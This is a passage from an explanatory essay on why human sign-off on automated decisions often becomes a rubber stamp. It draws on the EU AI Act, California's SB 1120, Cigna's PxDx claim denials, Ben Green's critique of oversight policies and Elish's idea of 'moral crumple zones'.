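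*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this awareness duty is hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers neglects how a system's design and the setting where people use it can cause the bias. A provider can warn users in the manual, but the organisation that buys the system decides how many cases each employee must clear a day. Awareness may not help much anyway, since clinicians in the chest X-ray study mentioned earlier followed wrong advice from a system they knew was unreliable.

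Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An official who approves 1,000 recommendations a day could formally meet all of these requirements. A regulator could argue that "support" includes enough time, or that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" at that speed, but the Act gives no figure for time or speed. Article 14 gives a number only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

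These duties do not apply yet. The rules for high-risk fields were to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, just six days before that date, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

| High-risk AI systems | Rules apply from |
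|---|---|
| Listed fields, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), attributes the delay mainly to the lateness of both the technical standards that explain how companies can comply and the national bodies that will check compliance. By October 2026, only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared. A later one could still define effective oversight through tests of what overseers catch, which would make Article 14 much harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. The amendment also weakened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so organisations now only have to take measures that support that understanding.

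The Act would probably not cover PxDx, even from 2027. The Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and its list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment in health insurance but not the payment of claims. Ordinary software development is not on the list either, so a company that lets engineers approve agents' changes without reading them will rarely break Article 14.

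### California's 2024 law

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, is more specific. It covers AI, algorithms and other software that insurers use to judge medical necessity, so an insurer can't avoid the law by arguing that its system isn't an algorithm. Software may not deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. A licensed doctor or another competent professional must make that decision after considering the provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

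A doctor who never opens the file cannot do this, so denials like those ProPublica described would break the law today. But the law applies only to plans that California regulates, and federal law exempts many employers' self-funded plans from state insurance rules.

The table compares what the three sets of rules require of the person who decides.

| | Minimum time per decision | Authority to refuse | Maximum workload | Minimum catch rate |
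|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | Yes, under the guidelines | No | No |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No | Yes | No | No |
| California's 2024 law | No | Yes | No | No |

California gives insurers at most 30 days to decide on a claim for past treatment, but sets no minimum time. The 2024 law also requires insurers to review how their software performs, but not how often their doctors notice its mistakes.

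Patients and regulators usually see only the signature, so in practice a signature alone can often satisfy these rules, although it should satisfy none of them. Van Terheyden's letter carried a doctor's name, and Cigna had used PxDx for more than a decade before journalists obtained the spreadsheet of each doctor's case counts.

A minimum review time would be easy to write into law but also easy to evade. Regulators would learn more if insurers had to report how many cases each doctor decides per hour and how often doctors reverse the software. They could also require a direct test in which outside doctors pick 100 claims that an insurer ought to pay but its software would reject, and the insurer mixes them in with its normal claims. If the insurer's doctors approved only five of them, the review would not be protecting patients, however long each decision took.

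### Green's case against relying on oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, doubts that better wording would solve the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials may overrule it, and some require officials' involvement to be meaningful. All assume that people can recognise when an algorithm is wrong, but the research Green reviews shows that they often cannot. People follow bad advice and reject good advice, and explanations of the software's output do not reliably improve their judgement.

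His second, more troubling step is that a rule requiring oversight can do harm if the oversight doesn't work but everyone believes it does. An agency can adopt an algorithm that the public would otherwise reject, because a human will supposedly catch the errors. When errors get through anyway, the agency and the software's seller can blame the human reviewer. Cigna is a private company, but its case fits the pattern, because PxDx would have been much harder to defend without doctors' signatures. A former official who helped conceive PxDx told ProPublica that executives had wondered whether such fast denials were legal, and that the company's lawyers approved the idea.

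Green wants to shift the burden of proof to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it.

The best reply is that an imperfect duty is still worth having, because it gives people something to enforce. The patients' surviving claims against Cigna rest on a promise and a statute that both require a doctor to decide. If the law had simply allowed software to deny claims, the 1.2 seconds spent on each one would not have supported the patients' case. Human review can also work under better conditions. The independent reviewer in van Terheyden's case, who had the medical record and did not work for Cigna, reached the right answer.

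This reply is a strong argument against abolishing oversight rules, but Green does not propose that. It is a weaker answer to his claim that the rules create false confidence, since PxDx ran for over a decade despite the duty to involve a doctor. His demand for evidence seems right for any process that depends on a person noticing mistakes. Public approval of each system makes more sense for a welfare agency than for a company's internal code.

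### Who answers for the signature

When a rubber-stamped decision does harm, the person who signed it is the easiest to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system's failure takes the blame in a similar way, protecting the system and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) traces this pattern through the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Early accounts of both stressed the operators' mistakes more than the confusing systems they had to take over.

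In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also faulted Uber for doing too little to keep its safety drivers from becoming complacent.

The phone is also the best reason not to take Elish's argument too far. People who oversee machines sometimes have real control and fail to use it. If they never had to answer for that, they would have less reason to pay attention or to refuse an impossible job. Elish argues that people are often blamed for more than they could control, which is compatible with holding them responsible for what they could control.

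A Cigna doctor with ten seconds per claim could not have found most of the wrong denials, so it would be unfair to blame the doctor for each one. The company that set the workload should answer for them. But the doctor did know that nobody had opened the files, and anyone who signs a letter implying a medical review that never happened is responsible for that false statement, however heavy the workload. The patients have sued Cigna, not its doctors, though ProPublica published three doctors' names.

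An engineer who approves agents' changes is in a similar position. They can't fairly be held responsible for every fault in 40 changes a day, but they can refuse to mark a change as reviewed if they haven't read it. This is easier if the employer offers an honest alternative, such as an approval marked "tests passed, code not read". If Cigna's doctors had signed denials "codes did not match, file not opened", patients and regulators would have known that no doctor had read the files, and the company would have had to hire more doctors or pay the claims.
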